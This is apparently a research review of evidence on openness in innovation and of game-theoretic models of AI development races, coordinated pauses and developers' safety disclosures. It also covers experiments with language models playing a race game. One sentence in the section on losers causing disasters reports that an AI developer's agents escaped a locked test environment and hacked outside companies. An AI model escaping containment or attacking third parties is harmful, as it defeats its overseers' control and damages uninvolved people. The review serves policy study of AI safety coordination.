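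Most of the extra work came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not used a given mouse before rose by 38 percent, while citations by those who had rose by 13 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gain was larger for Cre-lox mice (47 percent) than for Onco mice (27 percent). We would expect this difference if access caused the gain, because a non-profit laboratory had already been supplying Onco mice in defiance of DuPont.

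The Cre-lox estimate is based on only 28 mice, however, and a citation is an imperfect sign that someone used the mouse. Some researchers may also have switched from knock-out mice to the newly opened ones, which would lower citations in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect.

In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no evidence that openness discouraged people from creating new mice. But many of those people were academics, who build their careers on publications. DuPont, which had paid for much of the original technology, may have had different incentives.

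### Wartime secrets and patent libraries

Governments sometimes close research deliberately. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, for inventions including radar and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their work or filing for patents abroad. When the war ended, the office lifted nearly all of them at once.

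Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies under these orders shifted their patenting to other kinds of technology until at least 1960. Secrecy also made inventions harder to commercialise and held back later work that might have built on them. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier draft of the paper. The government had hidden the 1945 inventions for months at most and the 1940 inventions for up to five years.

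The inventions of 1940 and 1945 may have differed in other ways. Officials also picked inventions that mattered to the war, so the result may not apply to ordinary research. But the orders seem to have achieved their purpose, since Gross concludes that they kept sensitive technology out of public view.

A patent normally publishes an invention and gives the inventor a temporary monopoly on it, which makes it hard to tell how much the publishing matters. To separate the two effects, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, studied libraries. Before the internet, people outside Washington could consult patents only at designated libraries, and the patent office added many more after 1975. A new library made patents easier to read without changing anyone's rights.

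After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent compared with similar regions. Inventors drew more on ideas from elsewhere, and the effect was strongest in technologies where patents contain more useful information. In a 2018 draft, Furman and colleagues reported that the effect disappeared once patents were available on the internet, which supports the view that access to information caused the increase.

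The weak point is using patents to measure invention, because a library might teach local people how to apply for a patent without making them more inventive. The draft also found that new businesses and jobs followed, so the gain was probably not just in patent applications. Some of it may still have come at the expense of other regions, which a comparison between regions would count as growth.

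### A contest with and without early sharing

Celera's customers, the mouse researchers and the library users all worked with finished discoveries. The Bermuda Principles went further by requiring over a thousand scientists to release data while their project was still under way. In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week programming contest to study the effects of such early sharing.

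Researchers recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that holds programming contests, and divided them at random into three groups with similar skill ratings. Everyone had to write a program to compare and label a large number of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, everyone could see every submission immediately. In the third, code stayed hidden for a week and was visible after that.

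Programmers in each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, the top five shared all of it, with $500 for the winner. In the group that shared code immediately, the top five received half the money, and the other half went to people whose earlier code they said they had used.

| | Code hidden until the end | Code visible after one week | Code visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
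| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing reduced both entry and effort. About 14 percent of the open group submitted something, against 19 percent of the closed group. Participants in the open group made three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group, and said they had worked 10 hours rather than 14. But the open group's best programs were much better. Of its 33 active members, 30 read other people's code, looking at 34 submissions each on average, and many of them moved quickly to the methods that scored well. The gain was mainly near the top, and the median score was slightly lower than in the closed group.

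The open group also tried fewer approaches, 19 compared with 27 in the closed group. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that some of this difference must come from the open group's smaller number of submissions. But the open group's submissions were also more likely to share an approach. The chance that two picked at random used the same one was about 15 percent, compared with about 10 percent in the closed group.

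Convergence helped in this contest because the group settled on a good method, but it could do harm where the best method is not yet known. Boudreau and Lakhani mention aircraft landing gear, for which engineers pursued at least four designs before settling on retractable wheels. If everyone had copied the early leader, they might have stopped looking before they reached that design.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each rule, so a single brilliant programmer could account for much of the difference in the top scores. Early sharing would magnify that person's influence, because everyone else could copy the code. The group that began sharing after a week came out between the other two on most measures, which is reassuring but doesn't replicate the experiment. A bigger problem is that immediate sharing came with smaller prizes for the best programs, which may have led people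 to work less. Even the closed group saw everyone's scores, so it was less secretive than most companies.

Boudreau and Lakhani emphasize a trade-off in early sharing, in which people build on each other's work more but have less reason to do their own. They do not claim that early sharing generally produces better work. The contestants had no choice about whether to share and could only delay submitting, which Boudreau and Lakhani suspect some did to keep their ideas from rivals. An AI developer required to publish its progress might do the same.

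Openness increased the variety of research in the mouse study, which appears to contradict the contest's result. The results probably differ because the mice were finished tools that scientists could use to study their own questions, while the programmers were all trying to solve the same problem and could see who was ahead. AI developers are like the programmers when they compete to top the same benchmark, and like the mouse researchers when they build new products on a published model.

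### Rivals who shared their designs

Companies have sometimes shared their designs without being required to. The economic historian Robert Allen called this collective invention. His main example was the iron industry of Cleveland in north-east England, where competing firms told each other how their blast furnaces were built and how well they ran. When one firm tried a new design, the others could learn from the result and build on it. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* describes a similar exchange among American steelmakers between 1866 and 1885.

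Cornish mines also shared information about the steam engines that pumped water out of them. *Lean's Engine Reporter* regularly published details of each engine's design and how much work it did for the coal it burned, so engineers could see which designs performed best and adapt them. Nuvolari argues in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution* that such arrangements were a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation, and that scholars have neglected them because they concentrated on patents.

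Conditions in Cornwall favoured sharing. No single mine could set the price of copper or tin, so a better engine at one mine did not take customers from its neighbour. Many investors owned shares in several mines and profited when all of them improved. Engineers often worked for more than one mine, and good published figures brought them more work. Outsiders could also measure an engine's performance, so engineers could not simply make up the figures.

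Cornish mine owners cared mainly about their own coal bills, not about staying ahead of the mine next door, so they lost little by helping a neighbour. AI developers have far more to lose by helping a rival, because they compete for the same customers and some expect the winner to take nearly everything.

These histories are also weaker evidence than the gene and mouse studies. They have no comparison group, and historians are more likely to write about a district where sharing flourished than about one where it was tried and failed.

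### Who gains from faster progress

Hardly any of this research measures how sharing affected the one who shared. Williams counted papers and tests from the whole field, and Murray and colleagues counted citations from anyone, so neither study shows whether Celera or DuPont would have earned more by being open. A developer's choice depends on both the help it gets back and the boost to its rivals, and these studies measure the boost to rivals far better than the help. A 30 percent rise in follow-on work helps a field, but a leading company might take it as a reason to stay closed, because its rivals would do some of that work.

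Whether faster progress is welcome depends on what people do with it. When scientists avoided Celera's genes, patients lost diagnostic tests that few people would have opposed. If an AI developer publishes a method for training more capable models, a similar increase in follow-on work would help its rivals catch up and produce the close race that worried Bostrom. The same increase would be welcome if the developer had published a better safeguard. But the programming contest suggests that sharing very early could lead everyone to adopt the same safeguard, including its flaws. The contest lasted only two weeks, so it is weak evidence for this.

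The wartime orders are the only case here in which the government wanted to keep knowledge from spreading. They seem to have worked, and to have hindered later invention. But the patent office had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Inventors told the office their secrets when they applied for patents, while an AI developer need not tell any patent office about a new training method.

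## Does seeing what rivals are doing make a race safer?

Faster AI research can be more dangerous, and the danger depends partly on what rivals know about each other. Two developers that learn they are neck and neck may both cut corners, while a developer that sees its rival stop may feel able to stop too. Researchers have modeled learning about a rival's progress separately from learning that a rival has stopped. In all of these models, a race is safe if no disaster occurs, and the winner may be the one that causes a disaster.

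### How a lead buys safety

Later models of AI races build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team with a lead of 1 in capability could take every precaution and still tie with a rival that took none.

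A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by L and chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − L, and winning in that way is worth slightly less than s − L, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has a reason to overtake whenever

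s − L > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > L/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the laggard a reason to cut safety and overtake it, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4. The laggard could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent. With the same enmity, it would be zero with a lead of 0.5 and 80 percent with a lead of 0.1. If the teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

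### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors compared this case with two others. In the first, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the second, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1. The formulas then give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows neither capability has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether taking fewer precautions would change the result, so it takes every precaution.

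A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. But a weak team can win only against another weak team, and the chance that both are below 0.5 is about 6 percent. When all capabilities are public, the risk a team takes depends on the gap between them, and the chance that the two are within 0.5 of each other is 44 percent. Close races are much more common than races between two weak teams, so public knowledge raises the risk.

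Public knowledge can also lower the risk in the same model. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56 percent with private knowledge and 42 percent with public knowledge. A leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, while a leader that knows only its own capability never sets its safety above two-thirds.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

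Research involves luck, so the more capable team may lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this by adding decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If m stands for decisiveness,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance)).

When decisiveness is zero, each team is equally likely to win the race. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

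When two rivals are equally capable and know it, the equations imply a safety of 2/(e × m), again capped at 1. An enmity of 0.5 gives the following values:

| Decisiveness | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Safety that equal rivals choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

In an uncertain race, where decisiveness is low, a team that gives up some safety accepts a larger chance of disaster for only a slightly better chance of winning. That isn't worth doing even for close rivals, so the race is safe whatever they know about each other.

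At lower levels of decisiveness, private knowledge is the most dangerous condition, because teams that know they are weak take risks without knowing whether they need to. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. In their plain summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that "there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive".

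Equal rivals that can see each other respond strongly to any fall in decisiveness, because it directly reduces what they gain by cutting corners. Weak teams that know only their own capability respond much less, because a little more luck does little to reassure a team that expects to be behind. In this model, the race is never more dangerous when teams don't know their own capability than when each team knows only its own. That finding has little practical use, because developers test their own AI systems.

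### When the loser can cause the disaster

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that only the winner could cause an accident, but AI developers run risky systems long before anyone has won. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

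Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. This makes the race more dangerous in all three states of knowledge. Each team bears all of the lost speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer precautions. If nobody knows anything and enmity is 1, safety falls in proportion to the winner's share of responsibility, so it halves when both teams' precautions count equally (unless it was high enough for the cap to apply).

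When enmity is less than complete, weak teams become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose. But fairly strong teams then take the biggest risks, and they are more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus more on the leaders in this case, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with them.

### Missiles, satellites and unproved boasts

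Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had, it might have prevented much of that build-up.

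Soviet proof of progress in space had a different effect. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme until Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. The United States then launched its first satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December. Both countries now knew that the race was close.

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have not tried to catch up, including some with the skills to build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil.

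These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of public or private knowledge and a narrow or wide gap, and each case has other possible explanations. For example, countries that gave up nuclear weapons also received civilian technology in return and would have faced retaliation for breaking their word. The missile race is perhaps the most useful comparison for AI, because companies often announce rapid progress without giving outsiders a way to check it.

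### How decisive is the AI race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the steps to success become clearer. Early in the Second World War, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller and others still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

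On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published some evidence about how predictable AI progress is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgency of agreeing on safety measures across the industry outweighed this disadvantage.

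*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat expectations of rapid progress as a rough sign of high decisiveness. The sign is rough because a small lead may be worth no more than before if every developer speeds up together. Decisiveness depends on whether a little more effort reliably puts a developer ahead and whether the developer then stays ahead.

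Some evidence suggests that seeing what rivals are doing makes a race safer. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a developer knows roughly how much its next investment will improve its model, the race depends less on luck. Luck would matter even less if AI took over much of AI research, because the developer with the best model could use it to build a better one. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, partly made by AI, could come as early as 2027.

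But models can become much more capable with little change in loss. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A rival watching only the loss curve would have missed most of what made OpenAI's models better in those years.

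The sudden improvement in 2026 may also reflect OpenAI's own circumstances more than progress across the field. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, even the best-funded developers can lose a lot of time to technical trouble, as we would expect in a less decisive race. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the bend in the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it used a small sample of text.

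The AI race is probably in the middle range for now. Methods leak within months, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a company that leads on one test often trails on another. In that range, it is safer for rivals to know where they stand than to guess. The case for publishing such figures would weaken if AI began to automate its own development, because that could make a lead of a few weeks permanent. Governments would also want the information most at that point.

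Rivals could also learn more from OpenAI's disclosure about its speed than its position. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens and choose training data differently. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless responded "in kind" twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. No rule required him to, so in this case one disclosure seems to have led to another.

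Anthropic had taken a narrower route shortly before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions kept the details from rivals but left the public to rely on METR's judgement.

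### Knowing that a rival has stopped

Pachocki proposed that developers use loss to set common limits as well as to make comparisons. They could promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Each developer would then need to know whether the others had stopped at the limit.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models that problem with two firms. Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm decides to stop, and it cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is developing, a disaster could permanently wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

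If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than a fixed point. That point comes when the firms are level and the rate at which disaster threatens has caught up with the rate at which one more step would increase a firm's profits if its rival stood still. Neither firm then has a reason to go on unless its rival does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and will then prefer to stop as well.

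In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 as technology advances, and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. When they are level, a step forward raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 + g/2, where g is how strongly a lead affects the shares. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially with technology, at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches about 0.3 after one unit. The latest possible end of the race is therefore at

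log((0.3 + g/2) / 0.2) / 0.4.

If the firms split the prize evenly whatever happens, g is 0 and the race ends at about 1.0. If g is 1, the race may continue to about 3.5. Rivalry therefore makes the firms accept far more risk, but it does not make them race forever.

### When the news comes late

Now suppose that one firm stops and its rival learns of this only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the disaster that its rival may cause.

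Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a case in which development is already so dangerous that both firms should stop immediately. If the race continued, disaster would come after an average of one unit of time, taken here as a year. Stopping together is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth only 0.7 times.

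If the average delay in this example is longer than 15 units, endless racing becomes self-enforcing. Neither firm wants to stop alone, because disaster will probably strike before its rival finds out that it has stopped. The firms could also stop together, which would be the better outcome, but nothing guarantees that they will.

Faster detection rules out endless racing between firms that both know the other is rational. Each would still prefer to stop second, because it would gain some ground while its rival stood still. In this example, when detection is fast, outlasting the rival is worth about 7.5 times the average delay, and each unit of time that both keep racing lowers a firm's payoff by about 7.5. The expected wait is therefore about as long as the average delay. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that the race overshoots its fixed end point by an amount of the same order as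 the average detection delay, so cutting the delay from a year to a month should cut the overshoot by a similar proportion.

### Trust and the temptation to wait

Rivals may also doubt each other's willingness to stop. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop.

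| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or neither may ever stop |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

When trust is low, a firm that stopped would probably be stopping alone. When trust is moderate, a firm benefits from stopping together with its rival but not from stopping first. When trust is high, a firm benefits from stopping first, because the rival is likely enough to follow once it learns that the firm has stopped. If each firm puts that chance at 50 percent, two willing firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

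These thresholds are low because, in the example, stopping together is more than eight times as valuable as racing. Fudenberg and Koh picked the numbers to illustrate the regions, and nobody has estimated them for actual developers.

Surprisingly, faster detection can undo an agreement to stop together. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on the same day. Each could secretly carry on until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. If confirmation takes a long time, a firm that waits for it risks disaster for that whole period, which is a reason to stop as agreed. If confirmation comes quickly, waiting adds little risk, so both firms are tempted to wait and neither stops.

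Detection has to become faster still before it makes up for this damage. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can stop together when the average delay in detection is 2.5 units. When the delay is 1 unit, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it is half a unit, a firm can risk stopping first because its rival would hear of it soon enough to follow, and racing to certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium. If that chance is below about 5 percent, no speed of detection is enough.

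The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. It assumes that news of a stop is always true, but a published loss curve could stay flat while a developer kept improving its models with reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised this point in its response to OpenAI, and also noted that developers could use a pause to look for better training methods. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops cannot restart. An AI developer that had only paused could restart the next day, so its rivals would have to keep watching throughout the pause. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem for later work.

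### Davos and "Pacing the Frontier"

The heads of two leading developers have described their position in terms similar to the model's. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with these remarks, which suggest that both companies would rather stop together than race.

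On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and Kaplan signed it. Two days later the letter had 1,273 verified signatures, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

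The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They also said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, this is a coordination game rather than the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios called it, because each would stop if he knew that the others would.

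Fortune (2026) describes the need for a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The timing matters because developers are tempted to wait and see what their rivals do. If a rule stopped everyone on the same day and penalized delay, they would gain less by waiting.

The letter may have increased trust among the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company helped shape its language, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Each company now has some public evidence that the other is willing to consider a slowdown.

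Signing the letter is fairly weak evidence that a developer means to stop, because signing is easy and a developer that never meant to stop could sign too. The letter also does little to settle doubts between countries. Axios notes that American companies and officials fear a slowdown by the United States alone would let China take the lead, and a letter to Washington from employees of American companies does not show them what Chinese developers would do.

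### People and language models in a race game

Researchers have begun to test how players behave in simplified races. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a two-player game for people, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

In every round, each player chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more points in that round. The race has a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. When it ends, the player in front wins 100 points, or the two players split them if they are tied. The winner may then lose everything, and the chance of this depends on how often it chose unsafe development. The maximum chance is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

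A player that never plays safe can expect about 109 points against a rival that always does in the 10 percent version, 49 in the 60 percent version and 12 in the 90 percent version. A player that always plays safe can expect 59 against the same rival. A model of how strategies spread through a population predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three versions.

People did not behave so neatly, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the two riskier versions in their planned comparison. Their exploratory analysis linked players' later choices to what the opponent had just done, whether the player was ahead or behind, and how the player had started. People chose unsafe development more often after an opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

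Pham and colleagues compared the complete records of 340 people with those of language models. The people played unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. Among the models, GPT-5-nano did so in 17 percent of rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 33 percent, and Gemini models in 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but it did not reproduce the range of strategies that people used.

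A model may also choose a move without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. In another test with poor comprehension scores, the model's choices changed when the researchers swapped the letters that stood for safe and unsafe moves. These results do not show how well Claude or Gemini understood the game, but they are a reason to be careful when interpreting any model's moves.

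Small changes to the instructions affected other models too. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Anyone using such a model to predict whether leading or trailing companies would be less safe could therefore get opposite answers by changing the description of an executive.

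The human results are more useful because they suggest that people do respond to a rival's last move, as developers would have to if one developer's decision to stop were to lead others to stop. They also give some support to the concern that players who know they are behind take more risks. But everyone in these games can see everyone else's progress, so we can't tell from the results whether hiding it would have made players more careful. A setback in these games also hurts only the winner, whereas in an AI race, unlike an ordinary contest, a rival's carelessness could ruin even a developer that had stopped.

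## Why would a developer warn the world about its own model?

A developer that finds something dangerous in its own AI model can often decide whether anyone else hears about it, though models of a race usually take what rivals can see as given. A warning may drive away customers and alert rivals, so the developer needs a reason to give one.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why sellers might reveal the quality of their goods even if no law requires it, an argument economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers can check any score that a developer publishes. If nobody publishes, customers assume each one has the average score, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. Customers then know that a silent developer has 20, 40 or 60, an average of 40, so the developer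 with 60 publishes too. The developer with 40 follows for the same reason, and customers can infer that the last developer has 20.

If publishing takes effort, the process stops early. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only when it raises a developer's reputation by at least 15 points. The developer with 40 then stays silent, because setting itself apart from the one with 20 would raise its reputation by only 10. Warning people about a dangerous model can take a lot of work, since the developer has to confirm the finding, remove details that would help attackers and coordinate with whoever must fix the problem.

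Customers in the example also know that every developer has a score, but outsiders do not know whether a real AI developer has found a danger. A developer that reports no danger may have tested its model and found none, or may not have tested it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding one.

Finally, the five developers have only customers to impress. But a warning about an AI model also reaches rivals, and a developer may not want rivals to know how good its model is.

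### A warning with two audiences

Haotian Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, combines these complications in one model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). A developer tests its AI and privately learns whether the test produced checkable evidence of danger. It also knows whether its research is advanced, which here means it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent.

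The warning proves that the danger is real, and defenders respond, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. It does not describe the developer's progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. A rival may therefore take the warning as a hint that it is falling behind and speed up, a response called pursuit.

In Ding's worked example, 20 percent of projects produce a dangerous finding. Of those projects, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the others. After a warning, a rival that speeds up gains 4 if the developer is advanced and loses 6 if it is not. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if the rival thinks the developer is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced.

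A developer gets a return of 4 from issuing a warning, including its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward. Its reporting cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. An advanced developer loses 3 from pursuit and any other developer loses 1, because the advanced developer's lead is more valuable. If x is the chance of pursuit, an advanced developer warns when its reporting cost is below 4 − 3x, and any other developer when its reporting cost is below 4 − x.

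If rivals never pursued, advanced developers and others would each report a third of their findings. Advanced developers would then issue 70 percent of warnings, enough to make rivals want to pursue. If rivals always pursued, advanced developers would report 8 percent of their findings and others 25 percent. Advanced developers would then issue only 44 percent of warnings, too few to make pursuit worthwhile.

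The equilibrium lies between these two cases. Rivals pursue after 60.61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers report 18.18 percent of their dangerous findings, and others report 28.28 percent. Advanced developers issue 60 percent of warnings, and at that share a rival expects to do equally well by pursuing or keeping to its plans. Real companies do not choose their research schedules at random, but Ding gets similar results when speeding up costs some rivals more than others, so that only some respond to a warning by speeding up.

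In this example, a developer's silence gives little reason for suspicion. The figures imply about a 16 percent chance that a silent developer has a dangerous finding, down from 20 percent before it decided whether to speak.

### When rewards backfire

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them or offer legal protection to developers that come forward. Whether this makes an accident less likely is a separate question from who wins commercially. In the example, each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and each pursuit raises it by 4. The table shows what happens as this outside reward grows.

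| Outside reward | Total return from a warning | Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 11% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |

The changes are small because few projects produce a warning (4.24 percent when the return is 4). A higher return leads more developers to warn, including advanced ones. Rivals then have more reason to pursue, and they do so more often until the share of warnings from advanced developers returns to 60 percent. Until pursuit becomes certain, doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers pursuit, so pursuit quadruples. A regulator that only counted warnings and checked who sent them would see more reports from the same mix of developers and might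 think the policy was working.

In the model, a developer with no outside reward warns only because it would suffer from an accident itself. It stays silent if it expects pursuit to add more risk than defenders remove, so its voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. Publicity is an outside reward and removes this guarantee, because a developer that gains attention from a warning may issue it even when doing so makes an accident more likely.

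### A channel that rivals cannot read

Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a developer report a danger to people who can reduce it, while keeping the report from rivals and the public. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the developer's return is 3.75 instead of 4.

An advanced developer gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but it would lose 3 if rivals pursued its public warning. It therefore prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or 8.33 percent. If rivals pursued public warnings more often than that, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings would not be worth pursuing. The chance of pursuit per public warning therefore falls from 60.61 to 8.33 percent.

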